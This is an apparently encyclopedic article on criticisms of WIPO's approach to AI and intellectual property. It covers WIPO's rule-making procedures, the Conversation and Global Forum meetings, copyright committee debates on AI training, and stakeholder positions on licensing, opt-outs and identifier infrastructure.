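# Criticisms of WIPO's approach to AI and intellectual property

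## What WIPO does about AI and who decides

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) is the United Nations agency for intellectual property, which includes patents, copyright, trademarks, designs and trade secrets. States created it through a 1967 convention, and it became a UN specialized agency in 1974. It is based in Geneva and administers more than two dozen treaties, runs international registration systems, gives governments legal and technical help, and hosts the talks where states write new rules. It has 193 member states, according to a record of its assemblies.

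Developers copy vast numbers of works, many of them under copyright, to build generative AI models, which produce text, images or music on request. Countries differ on whether that copying needs permission or payment. Patent offices have also had to decide whether a machine can count as an inventor. WIPO has held public meetings on such questions since September 2019 but has adopted no rules about them. Critics consider this neglectful, and some also consider it biased. Defenders reply that states disagree, that rules written too early could do harm, and that meetings and technical work are what WIPO can usefully offer in the meantime.

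### How WIPO makes a rule

According to WIPO, its member states set its direction and its staff carry out their decisions. The staff form the Secretariat, led by the Director General, who since 2020 has been Daren Tang. Under the General Rules of Procedure (WIPO, 1970, last amended in 2023), the Director General sets meeting dates and drafts agendas, and the Secretariat prepares the documents and draft reports. The Secretariat has no vote, but it does have influence, since most agenda items come with a report from the Director General. *The Governance of the World Intellectual Property Organization* (Deere Birkbeck, 2014) treats the Secretariat's effect on agendas and outcomes as part of how WIPO is governed.

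Delegates from the member states work out legal detail in standing committees, which normally meet twice a year for five days. The Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights (SCCR) covers copyright and has held information sessions on AI. A second committee covers patents, and a third covers trademarks and designs. Industry associations, library groups and other organizations may attend as observers and speak when the chair invites them, but they cannot submit proposals or vote. The committees report each year to the General Assembly, where member states set the committees' mandates. Much of this reporting is routine. The news service IP-Watch (2017) reported that the main business of one Assembly was to note the committees' reports, while delegates held informal talks on the items still in dispute, including a proposed treaty on design law.

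If a standing committee finds that a draft treaty has advanced far enough, the General Assembly can call a diplomatic conference, which WIPO describes as a high-level meeting held solely to finish the negotiation. A treaty on AI would normally have to get through the committee, the Assembly and the conference, and states could stop it at any of them.

WIPO's written rules don't require unanimity for any of this. The General Rules let committees decide by simple majority, and the 1967 convention, as printed in WIPO's *Records of the Stockholm Conference, 1967*, requires two-thirds of the votes cast in the General Assembly. If all 193 members voted, 129 could carry a decision there and 65 could block it. In practice, delegations seldom vote on rules. They negotiate until nobody objects, and the chair then announces the decision, so a few determined states, or even one, can block what would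 take 65 to block in a vote. Deere Birkbeck describes a wider gap between WIPO's written rules and its practice, and notes that the legal counsel has to interpret the rules when somebody asks for a vote. At least one newer treaty includes the preference for consensus in its text. Under the Marrakesh Treaty of 2013, on books for blind and print-disabled readers, the assembly of parties "shall endeavor to take its decisions by consensus", in the text that IPPT reproduces.

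Member states usually avoid outvoting one another because a treaty binds only the states that join it. If a majority adopted a treaty over the objections of the countries with the largest publishers or AI companies, those countries would probably not join.

Smaller groups of WIPO members can sometimes act without the full membership's approval, though others may object. The Lisbon Union is a group of states within WIPO that has its own treaty on product names linked to a place of origin. In 2015 its 28 members called a diplomatic conference without needing the General Assembly's approval. The United States, South Korea and Japan, all outside the union, objected that it was writing a new treaty, which they said was a matter for all WIPO members. Deere Birkbeck recounts that the union went ahead and let outsiders speak but not vote, and that the United States also contested the use of WIPO's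 general budget to help pay for the conference.

For an internal evaluation covering 2015 to 2020, WIPO (2022) drew on 74 interviews and 172 survey responses to assess how well its committees work. Representatives of the member states thought that the committees did well as places for debate and guidance, but reported limited progress in developing and finalizing treaties. Of those surveyed, 65 per cent rated the Secretariat's support as excellent, though this figure is rough because fewer than a third of the people invited to the survey answered it. The finding on treaties concerns copyright, patents and trademarks generally, so slowness on AI may be due more to how WIPO works than to how it regards AI. The committees do eventually finish treaties, such as the design law treaty that states adopted in Riyadh in November 2024.

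Much of the argument about WIPO concerns what each of its activities can produce. At a discussion meeting, people speak and the Secretariat writes a summary, but states approve nothing and commit to nothing. Studies don't need states' agreement either. The 1967 convention lists publishing them among WIPO's functions, and their effect depends on who reads them. A non-binding recommendation counts as norm-setting, the negotiation of international rules, because member states have to agree on its wording, even though a national parliament may then ignore it. WIPO's members adopted one in 1999 on the protection of well-known trademarks. A treaty is law for the states that join it, but WIPO membership doesn't oblige a state to join any other treaty that WIPO administers. The complaint that WIPO has "produced nothing" on AI is therefore correct so far for recommendations and treaties, but not for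 meetings and studies.

Committee chairs often issue a summary of a session under their own responsibility, which readers can easily mistake for an agreed position. These summaries may carry an official WIPO document number, but the General Rules don't provide for them, and Deere Birkbeck calls their official status unclear.

### The WIPO Conversation

The Conversation is WIPO's series of open meetings on AI and other new technologies, at which no decisions are made. According to WIPO, the first session, on 27 September 2019, aimed at "collectively formulating the questions that policymakers need to ask". That aim is modest, and it is fair to judge the Conversation against it before asking whether WIPO should have aimed higher.

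On 13 December 2019 the Secretariat published a draft issues paper on IP policy and AI and opened a public consultation, which ran until mid-February 2020 and drew more than 250 submissions. It published a revised paper on 29 May. The second session, in July 2020, covered the protection of AI works and inventions and the treatment of data. The third, in November, covered trademarks and capacity building, meaning training and practical help for governments. Participants sent in almost 100 further written submissions for these two sessions. The issues paper was a list of questions, and WIPO's timeline has no stage at which member states would adopt answers, although the sequence of draft, comments, revision and debate looked much like rule-making.

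After that the series widened. It took the name "WIPO Conversation on IP and Frontier Technologies", and its subjects came to include data, software for IP offices and the metaverse, a term for shared virtual worlds. From September 2023 generative AI took over the programme. The order of subjects, from WIPO's list of sessions and WIPO's news archive, runs as follows:

| Session | Date | Subject |
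| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | September 2019 | AI and IP policy in general |
| 2 | July 2020 | AI works and inventions; data |
| 3 | November 2020 | AI and trademarks; capacity building |
| 4 | 2021 | Data |
| 5 | April 2022 | New technologies in IP administration |
| 6 | September 2022 | AI inventions |
| 7 | March 2023 | The metaverse |
| 8 | September 2023 | Generative AI |
| 9 | March 2024 | Training data |
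| 10 | November 2024 | AI outputs |
| 11 | 2025 | Copyright infrastructure |
| 12 | October 2025 | Synthetic media |

The last four sessions covered generative AI from its training data to its effects. At the ninth, panels discussed consent and payment for the works on which developers train models. In *The 9th WIPO Conversation on Intellectual Property and Frontier Technologies*, Polo-Jansen reports that one panelist compared the European Union, where owners can opt their works out of data mining, with the United States, which has no such system. The panelist said the European rule protects owners better but may leave European developers with less to train on. The tenth session covered AI outputs. WIPO's programme for it included a talk by the organization's chief economist on the case for restricting protection to human creations and a panel on human authorship. The eleventh was about copyright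 infrastructure, the systems for identifying works, managing rights and paying owners. The twelfth was about synthetic media, such as convincing imitations of a real person's face or voice, and its topics included whether intellectual property is the right branch of law to deal with them.

WIPO's *Summary of the Sixth Session* (2022) illustrates the Conversation's format. It describes five panels, followed by an exchange between national IP offices and an open floor. The Secretariat wrote the summary, and a WIPO consultant chaired the meeting, whereas member states elect the chair of a standing committee. One panel discussed Stephen Thaler, who had filed patent applications in several countries for inventions he attributed to an AI system called DABUS. Some panelists argued for allowing only human inventors, some for allowing AI inventors, and others for creating a new kind of right. On another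 panel, all the speakers called for global harmonization of the requirements for patents on AI inventions, though one of them, Michelle Azuaje Pirela, also warned that a lack of clear criteria could reduce interest in harmonization, particularly in emerging nations. The summary only attributes these views to their speakers. No one at the Conversation had to respond to the call for harmonization, which a delegation could have turned into a proposal in a committee.

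WIPO often cites attendance figures. It says almost 14,000 people from 172 countries took part over five years, and its 2026 figure for the period since 2019 is nearly 20,000. The sixth session drew 772 people from more than 107 countries. People in most of the world could therefore at least listen in, but the figures don't measure influence. A regular participant may be counted many times, and the totals don't show who chose the speakers or whether any government changed its law afterwards.

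### The Global Forum

In 2026 WIPO moved the subject to a new event, the Global Forum on IP and AI, which it plans to hold every year. The first forum met in Geneva and online on 9 and 10 November. WIPO's *Global Forum on IP and AI* describes the forum's purpose as helping states and other participants to exchange experience and build a shared understanding across all IP rights. Its guiding question is how the IP system should adapt to get the most from AI while keeping the human being at the heart of innovation and creativity. Attendance was free and open to all, though WIPO's invitation gave priority to its members and accredited observers. WIPO did not pay for travel.

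According to *首届知识产权和人工智能全球论坛聚焦治理新挑战*, a report by 王 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Tang opened the meeting with three more practical questions: what IP should protect and encourage in the age of AI, how the IP system can adapt faster, and how creators, AI developers and the public can arrive at workable licensing and payment. The panels covered authorship and inventorship, AI training, the protection of human characteristics such as voice and likeness, and the management of IP.

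The Forum replaces the Conversation for AI. WIPO describes this as an evolution from the "broader, exploratory nature" of the old series to an annual event on AI alone. A separate annual event covers other new technologies, starting with quantum computing.

The Forum appears to have produced no agreed text. Neither 王's report nor the short notice *世界知识产权组织召开首届知识产权和人工智能全球论坛* (2026) in China's IP newspaper, 中国知识产权报, mentions a declaration or a recommendation. WIPO had ruled out norm-setting beforehand and left decisions to the standing committees. 王 writes that participants generally thought the system needed a new balance between incentives, competition, access and the public interest, but this is a reporter's impression of the discussion and does not bind any state.

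One objection concerns timing. *From AI Policy to AI Infrastructure*, a July 2026 commentary on Tang's plans, pointed out that WIPO was already running the AI Infrastructure Interchange (AIII), its forum on technical tools such as identifiers and watermarks, and developing AI software for trademark examination months before member states had a dedicated meeting on the overall direction. Tang had set out the plan in an opening address to the member states' assemblies, and the states control WIPO's budget. Still, an address gives them little oversight, and technical choices about how to label works could narrow the legal options later without anyone having voted on those choices.

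Critics say that WIPO has talked about AI for seven years without producing any norms, and that its work leans towards rights holders, the people and companies that own copyright and related rights. They also say that it neglects access to knowledge and the needs of developing countries, despite the Development Agenda, the 45 recommendations its members adopted in 2007 to make its work serve development.

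## What the official records show about rules and treaties

Member states negotiate copyright rules in the SCCR, so its records are the best evidence of whether WIPO's discussions of AI have led to new ones. By the end of its forty-eighth session, in May 2026, the committee had held four information sessions on generative AI and commissioned one study, but it had not begun to negotiate a rule on the subject.

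### AI under "Other Matters"

The SCCR has discussed a treaty to protect broadcasting organizations since 1998. It has also discussed limitations and exceptions, the rules that let libraries, schools and others use works without permission, at every session since 2012. Each subject has its own place on the agenda. Copyright in the digital environment has been under the last heading, "Other Matters", since December 2015, according to WIPO's *Report on the Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights (SCCR)* (2026). The committee discusses AI as part of that topic. The same heading covers artists' royalties on resold works, theatre directors' rights and requests for studies on subjects such as technical standards.

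This left the committee very little time for proposals on AI, as the International Publishers Association's *SCCR 48 Blog Day 4* shows. On the morning of the fourth day of a five-day session, delegates went through a study already under way on audiovisual authors' pay, a proposal for a similar study on performers, the resale royalty, an Indonesian proposal on digital royalties, the AI study and the requests of the Latin American and Caribbean group, GRULAC. The committee then spent the whole afternoon, about four hours, on AI, but used it to hear 13 invited speakers discuss national policies, court cases and the creative industries.

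AI remains under "Other Matters" on the committee's agenda because members have not agreed to move it. The Centre on Knowledge Governance's *Analysis of Agenda Items for WIPO SCCR 48* (2026) notes that "Other Matters" lack a specific mandate from the General Assembly, but that the committee can add a standing item without the Assembly's permission.

The emphasis on information goes back to November 2023. Hackett (2023), in *Broad cross-regional support for L&Es at WIPO*, reports that Group B, the developed countries, proposed an information session on generative AI that month, while GRULAC wanted a separate agenda item on the digital environment. Group B's session was approved, and GRULAC was invited to draft a work plan. The first session took place in April 2024, and others followed in April 2025, December 2025 and May 2026. The members agreed on another session for SCCR 49, at which states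 would brief each other.

Some of the people these sessions are meant to help don't want more of them. At SCCR 47, AEPO-ARTIS, a European association of performers' organizations, asked delegations to stop requesting them. In WIPO's *Statements* (2025), a collection of texts from that meeting, AEPO-ARTIS argues that the sessions take up time in an overloaded week and add nothing to WIPO's own Conversation. It wanted the committee to turn to GRULAC's plan.

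### GRULAC's work plan

IP-Watch's *New Proposal at WIPO SCCR to Explore Use of Copyrighted Works* (2015) reported GRULAC's original complaint, which was that the rights in WIPO's two internet treaties of 1996 did not fit new digital uses of works very well. The complaint did not concern AI. GRULAC returned to the subject in its *Propuesta de análisis de los derechos de autor en el entorno digital* (2023), which is about music streaming. Performers usually sign their exclusive rights, meaning the power to refuse permission, over to producers, so they have nothing left to bargain with when a streaming platform wants their recordings. GRULAC therefore wanted performers to have a right to payment that no contract could remove.

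AI entered a year later, in GRULAC's *Borrador del plan de trabajo sobre derecho de autor* (2024), and takes up more of GRULAC's *Revised Draft Work Plan on Copyright in the Digital Environment* (2025). Over the same period the group lowered its legal ambitions:

| Version | AI | Place on the agenda | International rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCCR/43/7, March 2023 | Not mentioned | A separate item | The Secretariat to propose ways of securing fair pay |
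| SCCR/45/4, April 2024 | A study of training, permission and payment, ready by the end of 2024 | A permanent place | A study of a possible legal framework for fair pay |
| SCCR/47/7, October 2025 | A similar study, talks on enforcement against developers abroad, and a guide to good practice | No request in the text | Not an aim "for the time being" |

The 2024 version of the plan had a calendar that assigned most tasks to a session. In 2025 GRULAC replaced this calendar with two undated steps and stated that the plan implied no commitment to any position on the merits. The Centre on Knowledge Governance counts the study of AI training as a 2025 addition, but GRULAC had already asked for it in April 2024.

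The 2025 version still asks for more than a reading list. GRULAC kept its request for model law references, which national legislators could copy, and added the guide on the proper use of protected works in generative AI, which would cover fair payment, among other subjects. Third World Network's *WIPO* (2026), an account of SCCR 48 by a group that campaigns for developing countries, quotes GRULAC as expecting the plan to result in such a guide. If the committee endorsed one, it would work much like a non-binding recommendation, because courts and parliaments could cite it as the view of WIPO's members.

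According to AEPO-ARTIS, some delegations, which it doesn't name, oppose the plan because they fear it will lead to norm-setting. AEPO-ARTIS replies that performers want countries to apply existing treaties better and don't want new ones.

At SCCR 47, in December 2025, the committee accepted one part of the plan. It asked the Secretariat for a study on policy or regulatory approaches to AI training and copyright, including practices on permission, enforcement and payment. GRULAC had written "solutions", but the committee settled on "approaches". The International Publishers Association's *IPA at SCCR 47* reports that negotiations that week ran until two in the morning. WIPO's summary by the chair records that preparing the study "does not imply any commitment on the Work Plan", so states that dislike the plan could accept the study without agreeing to anything else.

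At SCCR 48, law professor Daniel Gervais gave a brief update on the intended scope of what was by then called a scoping study, and members agreed to set aside time for "substantial discussions" of it at the next session, according to WIPO's *Summary by the Chair* (2026). The International Publishers Association adds that the study now had authors and that Gervais hoped to present it at SCCR 49. That session was scheduled for 30 November to 4 December 2026. No account of its outcome had been found by 5 December, so it was still unclear whether the committee had received the study. Even if presented on schedule, the study would arrive about two years after the date GRULAC first proposed.

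### A binding proposal on another subject

Indonesia has gone further than GRULAC. At SCCR 47 it proposed a legally binding instrument on the governance of copyright royalties in the digital environment, and at SCCR 48 it presented draft elements for a text. Pakistan and Qatar supported the idea in December 2025. Pakistan did so because it saw a link to transparency, fair pay and consistent royalty systems across borders. Brazil backed the draft elements in May. The International Publishers Association describes the general reaction in May as mixed.

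The proposed binding treaty is mainly about streaming royalties, not AI. The Centre on Knowledge Governance describes it as centred on phonograms (sound recordings) and audiovisual works, and on how royalties from their digital use reach the people entitled to them. It would matter for AI if states came to count training a model as a use that earns royalties, but a treaty on distributing royalties would not settle whether training needs permission. The committee also has a plan that deals with AI, but its sponsors say they are not seeking binding rules.

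### Who resists a standing item

Third World Network reports that, before SCCR 48 adopted its agenda, Brazil complained that more than half of it went to two "remnants of the pre-digital age", the standing items on broadcasting and on limitations and exceptions. Brazil said one of them had not progressed in at least two decades. If the committee again failed to agree on a diplomatic conference for the broadcasting treaty, Brazil wanted to drop that item and give the time to the digital environment and AI. It wanted to keep limitations and exceptions, which it called a major element of the Development Agenda. The chair noted the complaint, said delegates could raise the digital environment under "Other Matters", and moved on.

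GRULAC also asked in May for AI to have a place on the substantive agenda, although its written plan had not included this request. It is less clear which states oppose the idea. Japan came closest to open opposition when it said that broadcasting should have "top priority over other agenda items". At the 2025 General Assembly, the Asia and the Pacific Group supported further information sessions on generative AI but wanted the committee's workload to stay balanced, according to the Centre on Knowledge Governance's *Excerpts from Delegation Statements on the SCCR at the 2025 General Assembly* (2025). In a statement for SCCR 47 published by the Council of the EU (2025), the European Union found it helpful that WIPO already provides a global forum on generative AI and copyright, but this does not show whether it would support a standing item. The International Publishers Association reports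 a clear split in May over a standing item on the resale royalty, not on AI.

The chairs' summaries show almost nothing about how close member states were to agreement on AI. On both GRULAC's plan and Indonesia's draft, the summary of SCCR 48 records only, in the same two sentences, that member states and observers made statements and that discussions will continue. It doesn't record who objected or why, or that GRULAC had asked for a standing item. The summary of SCCR 47 does show how close states were to a broadcasting treaty, because it sorts the draft articles into those that raised no concerns, those with support in principle and those still in dispute.

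Some of the negotiations take place out of public view. At SCCR 48, the broadcasting talks moved into informal consultations limited to group coordinators and five delegations per group. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), which campaigns for access to knowledge and medicines, told the 2026 assemblies that WIPO increasingly conducts important norm-setting negotiations in secret. Its criticism was general and did not mention AI (KEI, 2026).

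### The case for holding off

Defenders of WIPO can point out that national laws and policies on AI differ and that many are still changing. At SCCR 48, India, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam presented initiatives that, according to the International Publishers Association, covered "a vast range", and other speakers reviewed a growing number of court cases in India, China, the United States and Europe. Ukraine said at SCCR 47 that it had drafted exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works, based on the European Union's model. A government that is waiting for its own courts or parliament to act has an obvious reason not to commit to a position at WIPO.

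WIPO treaties also take a long time to negotiate. Broadcasting has been on the committee's agenda at every session since 1998 and was the subject of two special sessions in 2007, yet in May 2026 the chair still listed three main areas of disagreement. States adopted the treaty on genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge in May 2024, about 25 years after Colombia first raised the subject at WIPO. At that pace, talks on AI that began now would finish around 2050, when the technology covered by the text would probably be obsolete.

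The broadcasting talks are a weaker precedent than they look, though, because much of the delay comes from a dispute over scope. The United States wants a single right against the unauthorized retransmission of live signals, while the United Kingdom wants the treaty to cover catch-up and on-demand services as well. KEI argues in *WIPO General Assembly 2026* (2026) that broadcasters could have had an anti-piracy treaty at any time in the past two decades if it had not also given them unneeded rights over content. KEI has long opposed those rights, but the split among governments supports its point. Narrower projects have gone faster. In 2009, Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay proposed a draft of what became the Marrakesh Treaty, and states adopted the treaty four years later.

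Another defence is that meetings are useful in themselves, because officials who understand the technology will write better laws at home. AEPO-ARTIS, though impatient with the committee's information sessions, called the Conversation "an ideal platform" for understanding the challenges of AI. That is a participant's opinion and can't show whether any country legislated differently as a result. WIPO's 2022 evaluation can't show this either, since it dealt with the committees and only covered the years up to 2020.

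### What KEI and IBM warned against in 2020

Early support for the argument from caution came from an unusual pair, the technology company IBM and KEI, a group that normally campaigns for looser intellectual property rules. At the Conversation's second session, in July 2020, James Love of KEI spoke directly after Anita Shaw, a lawyer for IBM in the United Kingdom. In the speaking notes that KEI (2020) published, Love agreed with IBM that it was important to be cautious and not to set norms before understanding their consequences. He also shared its view that patent and copyright law had been designed for humans and not machines.

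KEI had given its own reasons that February, in reply to the Secretariat's draft issues paper. The Secretariat had asked whether it was too early to consider changes to patent policy while the effects of AI were still unfolding. KEI (2020) answered that it was "far too early". Love wrote that people could barely define the terms or tell where the technology and its economics were going. Governments could easily create the wrong rights, and those would be extremely hard to undo, presumably because their holders would lobby to keep them.

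Love's main worry was a new exclusive right over data. He expected AI to bring large returns to scale, because the firm with the most data builds the better service, which then brings in more data. He gave search engines and self-driving cars as examples. If the law also let that firm shut others out of its data, competitors might never catch up, so he thought society would probably need less protection of data. He expected companies seeking unearned income to drive the lobbying for any such right, and he expected enforcing it to involve very high transaction costs. He also told the July meeting that new regimes of this kind tend to leave out exceptions, citing the exclusive rights that some laws give over drug test data.

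As evidence, he compared Europe, which has special rights for databases and broadcasters, with the United States, which has neither but, he said, leads in streaming and database services. The comparison is suggestive at best, because American firms had other advantages, such as a large home market and plentiful capital.

KEI did want some questions settled. In the same February reply, it said that only humans should get copyright and that inventions by AI should get no patents. It warned that countries without exceptions for machine learning would fall behind. If the law treated training as infringement, KEI wanted at least an exception for research or non-commercial use. In some areas it also saw a use for compulsory licences, which allow use without the owner's consent in return for payment. Other respondents were also cautious and had similar priorities. The libraries' federation IFLA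 did not think incentives to develop AI were so lacking as to justify new rights in AI output, and it warned that premature legislation might not last.

### Whether the warning still holds in 2026

The part of KEI's argument that relied on how little was known about AI is weaker now. In early 2020 generative AI was a research subject, and most officials had never used it. Six years later, courts on three continents are hearing cases about it, governments are drafting laws, and the SCCR has held four information sessions. The technology is still almost as hard to predict, but the legal question of whether developers may copy works for training, and on what terms, is now well defined.

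Waiting also has a drawback now that it didn't have in 2020. Sylvie Forbin, the deputy director general for copyright, closed the April 2025 information session by saying that fragmentation was her main concern, according to the International Publishers Association's *SCCR 46 Blog Day 4*. She was referring partly to countries adopting different legal frameworks. Governments will find it harder to give up those frameworks once companies have built their businesses around them. A year later, she was still asking delegates to stay open to identifying "if and at what juncture" multilateral work would be timely.

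Love's point about irreversible mistakes is stronger, because a treaty is harder to repeal than a statute. It also applies to what GRULAC wants, since the October 2025 plan includes studies on payment, contracts, enforcement and technical protection but none on limitations and exceptions, the omission Love warned about. A state could reasonably object to that omission without believing that all rules on AI are premature.

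That argument is much less persuasive against a short, non-binding recommendation that members could revise. Such a recommendation might cover research and education. The Centre on Knowledge Governance compared recent studies and bills in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Brazil, India and elsewhere. It found different approaches to protecting works in commercial training, but a shared interest in letting public, non-commercial research and education institutions use works for AI. The Centre favours such exceptions, so it may overstate this shared interest, and the SCCR's older negotiations on exceptions for research have stalled. But the committee has not tested whether its members could agree on a recommendation limited to these uses.

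## What rights holders, developers and user groups have told WIPO

The organizations that speak at WIPO disagree about whether developers need permission to copy songs, books or films to train a model, whether they should pay, how owners can refuse, and how much developers must reveal about the works they used. Because each organization writes its own statement, these conflicts are more openly expressed in the statements than in the official summaries of the SCCR.

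### Permission and payment

CISAC is a confederation of the societies that collect royalties for songwriters, visual artists and other authors. At the Conversation's eighth session, in September 2023, CISAC (2023) asked that creators be free to license their works for training and be paid for it, or to refuse. It opposed broad new exemptions for developers. Like KEI in 2020, it also thought machine-made output should get no copyright.

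By the ninth session, in March 2024, CISAC (2024) had turned these principles into duties. Developers would have to get a licence, pay fairly for it, keep detailed records of the works they trained on and make those records available to rights holders. CISAC argues, partly on economic grounds, that when a company trains without a licence, creators lose both the fee and some of their market, since the model's output can stand in for human work. CISAC offered its members' help with licensing, and they would probably sell many of the licences. It therefore has a direct interest in the outcome, but it also has long experience of how such licensing works.

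Creative Commons, which publishes a widely used set of free copyright licences, also addressed the eighth session. Its policy director, Brigitte Vézina, said copyright must continue to let people study and learn from earlier works, "including by analyzing past works using automated means". She asked WIPO not to promote an expansion of copyright, which she called a blunt tool for dealing with generative AI. At the third session, IFLA's *3rd WIPO Conversation on AI and IP*, a statement also made on behalf of Creative Commons, had similarly said that libraries' work depends on adequate copyright exceptions.

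Creative Commons and CISAC disagree about how the law should treat the copies that software makes in order to learn. A person can learn from a book without copying it, but software usually has to make a copy first, and copyright controls copying. CISAC wants that copy to require the owner's permission, while Creative Commons wants to protect the learning that the copy makes possible. Creative Commons doesn't side fully with developers in its statement, though. Vézina left open how creators should be rewarded, and she wanted WIPO to help develop flexible norms that would increase transparency and give creators choices.

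### The dispute over opt-outs

Rights holders disagree about whether to improve or reject the European Union's opt-out, under which developers may mine works for commercial purposes unless the owners object.

At the eleventh session, in April 2025, CISAC (2025) complained that robots.txt, the file a website uses to list what automated crawlers should leave alone, can't easily express a choice for each work and that crawlers can ignore it. CISAC also said that licensing is impossible unless developers disclose what they used, and that the disclosures then planned in the EU would be too vague. It wanted them to include the codes that already identify songs and songwriters.

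The screenwriters think the opt-out system is unlawful. The Federation of Screenwriters in Europe (2025) reports that its general delegate, Denis Goulette, told the SCCR's information session in April 2025, "No Formality, No Opt-Out". The slogan refers to Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, which bars countries from requiring foreign authors to complete formalities, such as registration, before they can enjoy or exercise their rights. In remarks at the European Parliament, reproduced in senariografoi.gr's *The FSE at the European Parliament*, the federation argued that having to object is also a formality. It relied on *Soulier and Doke*, a 2016 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, and concluded that any opt-out is incompatible with international copyright law. A joint letter from creators' groups, published by the European Writers' Council in June 2025, made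 the same argument.

The judgment is narrower than that. It concerned a French scheme that let a collecting society license digital editions of out-of-print books unless the author objected within six months. The Court rejected the scheme largely because nothing guaranteed that each author would hear about it, though it accepted that consent can sometimes be implied. Unlike the EU's data mining rule, the scheme was also not an exception to copyright. If Berne allows an exception with no opt-out, it is hard to see why adding an opt-out would breach the treaty, since that gives authors more control.

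The screenwriters' second argument, based on the three-step test, avoids this problem. *FSE Talks for Screenwriters Guilds in Europe* (2025), script.ie's announcement of a training session, calls the formalities rule and the three-step test "two powerful weapons" in the treaty. The test limits exceptions to special cases that don't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. CISAC told the ninth session that extending exceptions without an opt-out to commercial training might fail this test. The European Writers' Council went further at SCCR 44, in November 2023, and asked for clarification that data mining rules don't cover generative AI at all. Whether training fails the test depends mainly on how much it damages the market for human work, which is a question of evidence as well as law. WIPO administers the Berne Convention but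 has no power to rule on what it means.

### Developers at the same meetings

AI companies also took part in these discussions. WIPO's *Provisional Program* (2025) for the eleventh session listed speakers from Google, Microsoft, the Japanese technology company SoftBank and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also included a debate on opt-outs. Ed Newton-Rex of Fairly Trained, which certifies models trained with permission, was to speak for rights holders, and Andrew Gass, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, for developers. The programme lists speakers but not their arguments, so the greater detail in CISAC's published statements does not show that developers said less.

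CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, asked WIPO in 2020 to help member states understand the importance of "balanced" protection for AI innovations. BSA's *WIPO Conversation on Intellectual Property (IP) and Frontier Technologies* (2024) records that the software association sent its senior policy director, Joseph Whitlock, to the tenth session. WIPO's *AI and IP Infrastructure*, a factsheet based partly on the eleventh session, describes developers' concerns in more detail. They want broad access to every type of work and worry that disclosing their training data would expose trade secrets. The factsheet also lists the cost of checking owners' preferences as an issue. This is WIPO's paraphrase, and the companies themselves might put their concerns more strongly.

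WIPO listed 34 speakers for the eleventh session's open floor. Seven were government officials and seven came from rights holders' organizations, including CISAC and the record industry's IFPI. Google, Hugging Face, KEI and Creative Commons had one speaker each. Several others worked for small companies that sell data or licensing tools. The list leans towards rights holders, but it doesn't show whether WIPO preferred them or they were keener to speak.

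The statements are good evidence of what an organization wanted on a given date, and CISAC's three show that its position stayed the same for 19 months. The statements don't show how many people agree. CISAC says it represents more than five million creators, but when Creative Commons consulted its own community in 2023, some creators saw AI as a serious threat to their income and others enjoyed using it. An organization's claims about markets, such as how often AI output replaces human work, also need evidence from someone with less at stake.

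### What AIII is for

WIPO launched the AI Infrastructure Interchange (AIII) on 17 March 2026 and says more than 1,700 people registered for the launch. The project covers identifiers, watermarks, metadata (information attached to a file) and systems for recognizing content. The FAQ in WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange* calls the project a neutral forum that "will not set policy or legal standards". It refers legal questions to the standing committees and the Conversation, whose role on AI has since passed to the Global Forum.

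A Technical Exchange Network does the detailed work. It started with over 90 experts from technology companies, rights holders, universities and civil society, and its first task is to map the existing tools and the problems AI creates for them. WIPO's claim to be neutral depends on whether people can discuss these tools without taking a side on permission and payment.

### How a song would reach a training set

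When a songwriter registers a new song with a collecting society, the song gets an ISWC, a code for musical works. The songwriter has an IPI number, which identifies creators and publishers. The recording has a separate code, because a record company often owns it. The company sends the details to streaming services in a message format from DDEX, a standards body for the music industry. Software can easily store the names of both owners. But training an AI model on the recording also copies the song, so the law or a contract has to settle whether each owner can refuse permission.

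The songwriter then states her terms in machine-readable form. She allows training for medical research but wants payment from commercial music generators. She could put these terms on her website, which wouldn't cover copies elsewhere, attach them to the audio file, or enter them in a central register. The biggest policy choice is how to treat songs with no entry. If developers may train on them by default, the register is an opt-out system and owners have to register any restrictions. Otherwise, developers have to find the owners and ask permission. The screenwriters would object to an opt-out system regardless of its technical quality.

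Next, a developer's crawler finds the song on a fan's page, where somebody has removed the metadata. Software can calculate an identifier, such as the International Standard Content Code, from the sound itself and look for a match in the register. WIPO's factsheet mentions that identifiers may not stay consistent across copies and extracts, that two copies may come with conflicting instructions, and that checking billions of files is expensive. Where no law requires developers to respect an owner's preference, they decide whether to respect it. Governments would have to choose who pays for the checks and which instruction prevails. A country with an exception for research would also have to decide whether a university may train on the song when its owner has said no.

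If the developer keeps the identifiers with its training data, the songwriter can later send an automated query asking whether her song is there. WIPO suggests such queries as a possible way to inform owners, and they might reveal less than a full public list. At the AIII launch, the International Publishers Association (2026) said that ISBNs, the standard numbers for books, had been crucial in identifying the titles in Books3, a pirated dataset that some AI companies downloaded. But somebody has to require the developer to keep the records and answer the query, and finding out that her song was used helps the songwriter only if the law gives her a legal claim.

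Payment also requires deciding whether the fee is for including the song in the training set or depends on how much the song contributed to each output. A fee for inclusion requires only a record that the developer used the song, but a fee based on contribution requires attribution technology, which WIPO says still faces substantial challenges. When a training set contains billions of works, it is very hard to determine how much one of them influenced a particular output.

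WIPO is right that most of these tools could operate under different laws, though particular designs may not. If a register had an entry for "licence required" but none for "an exception applies", it would suit countries that require permission much better than countries that don't. Companies that built their systems around that register would have a reason to oppose changing it.

### Who sits in the network

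Under WIPO's *Framework for the Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange (AIII) Technical Exchange Network (TEN)* (2026), the Secretariat chooses the network's members from applicants, aiming for a mix of regions, sectors and company sizes. The network holds at least four meetings a year, which are closed to outsiders. Members may repeat what they hear but may not reveal who said it. They decide by consensus. They must not argue for policies or promote products in which they have a direct financial interest. The Secretariat can remove members who break the rules, and it can amend the rules after consulting the network.

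Applicants who work mainly in law, policy or lobbying need a compelling case to be admitted. This keeps out many of the people who speak for record companies and publishers at WIPO, but it probably affects user groups more. A large music company can send its engineers instead, while a small campaign for access to knowledge may have none. Under the framework, rights holders and individual creators need not be technical experts if they have engaged with the technical side of such tools, but there is no similar provision for librarians or teachers. Including creators makes practical sense because they will have to use the tools, but so will libraries.

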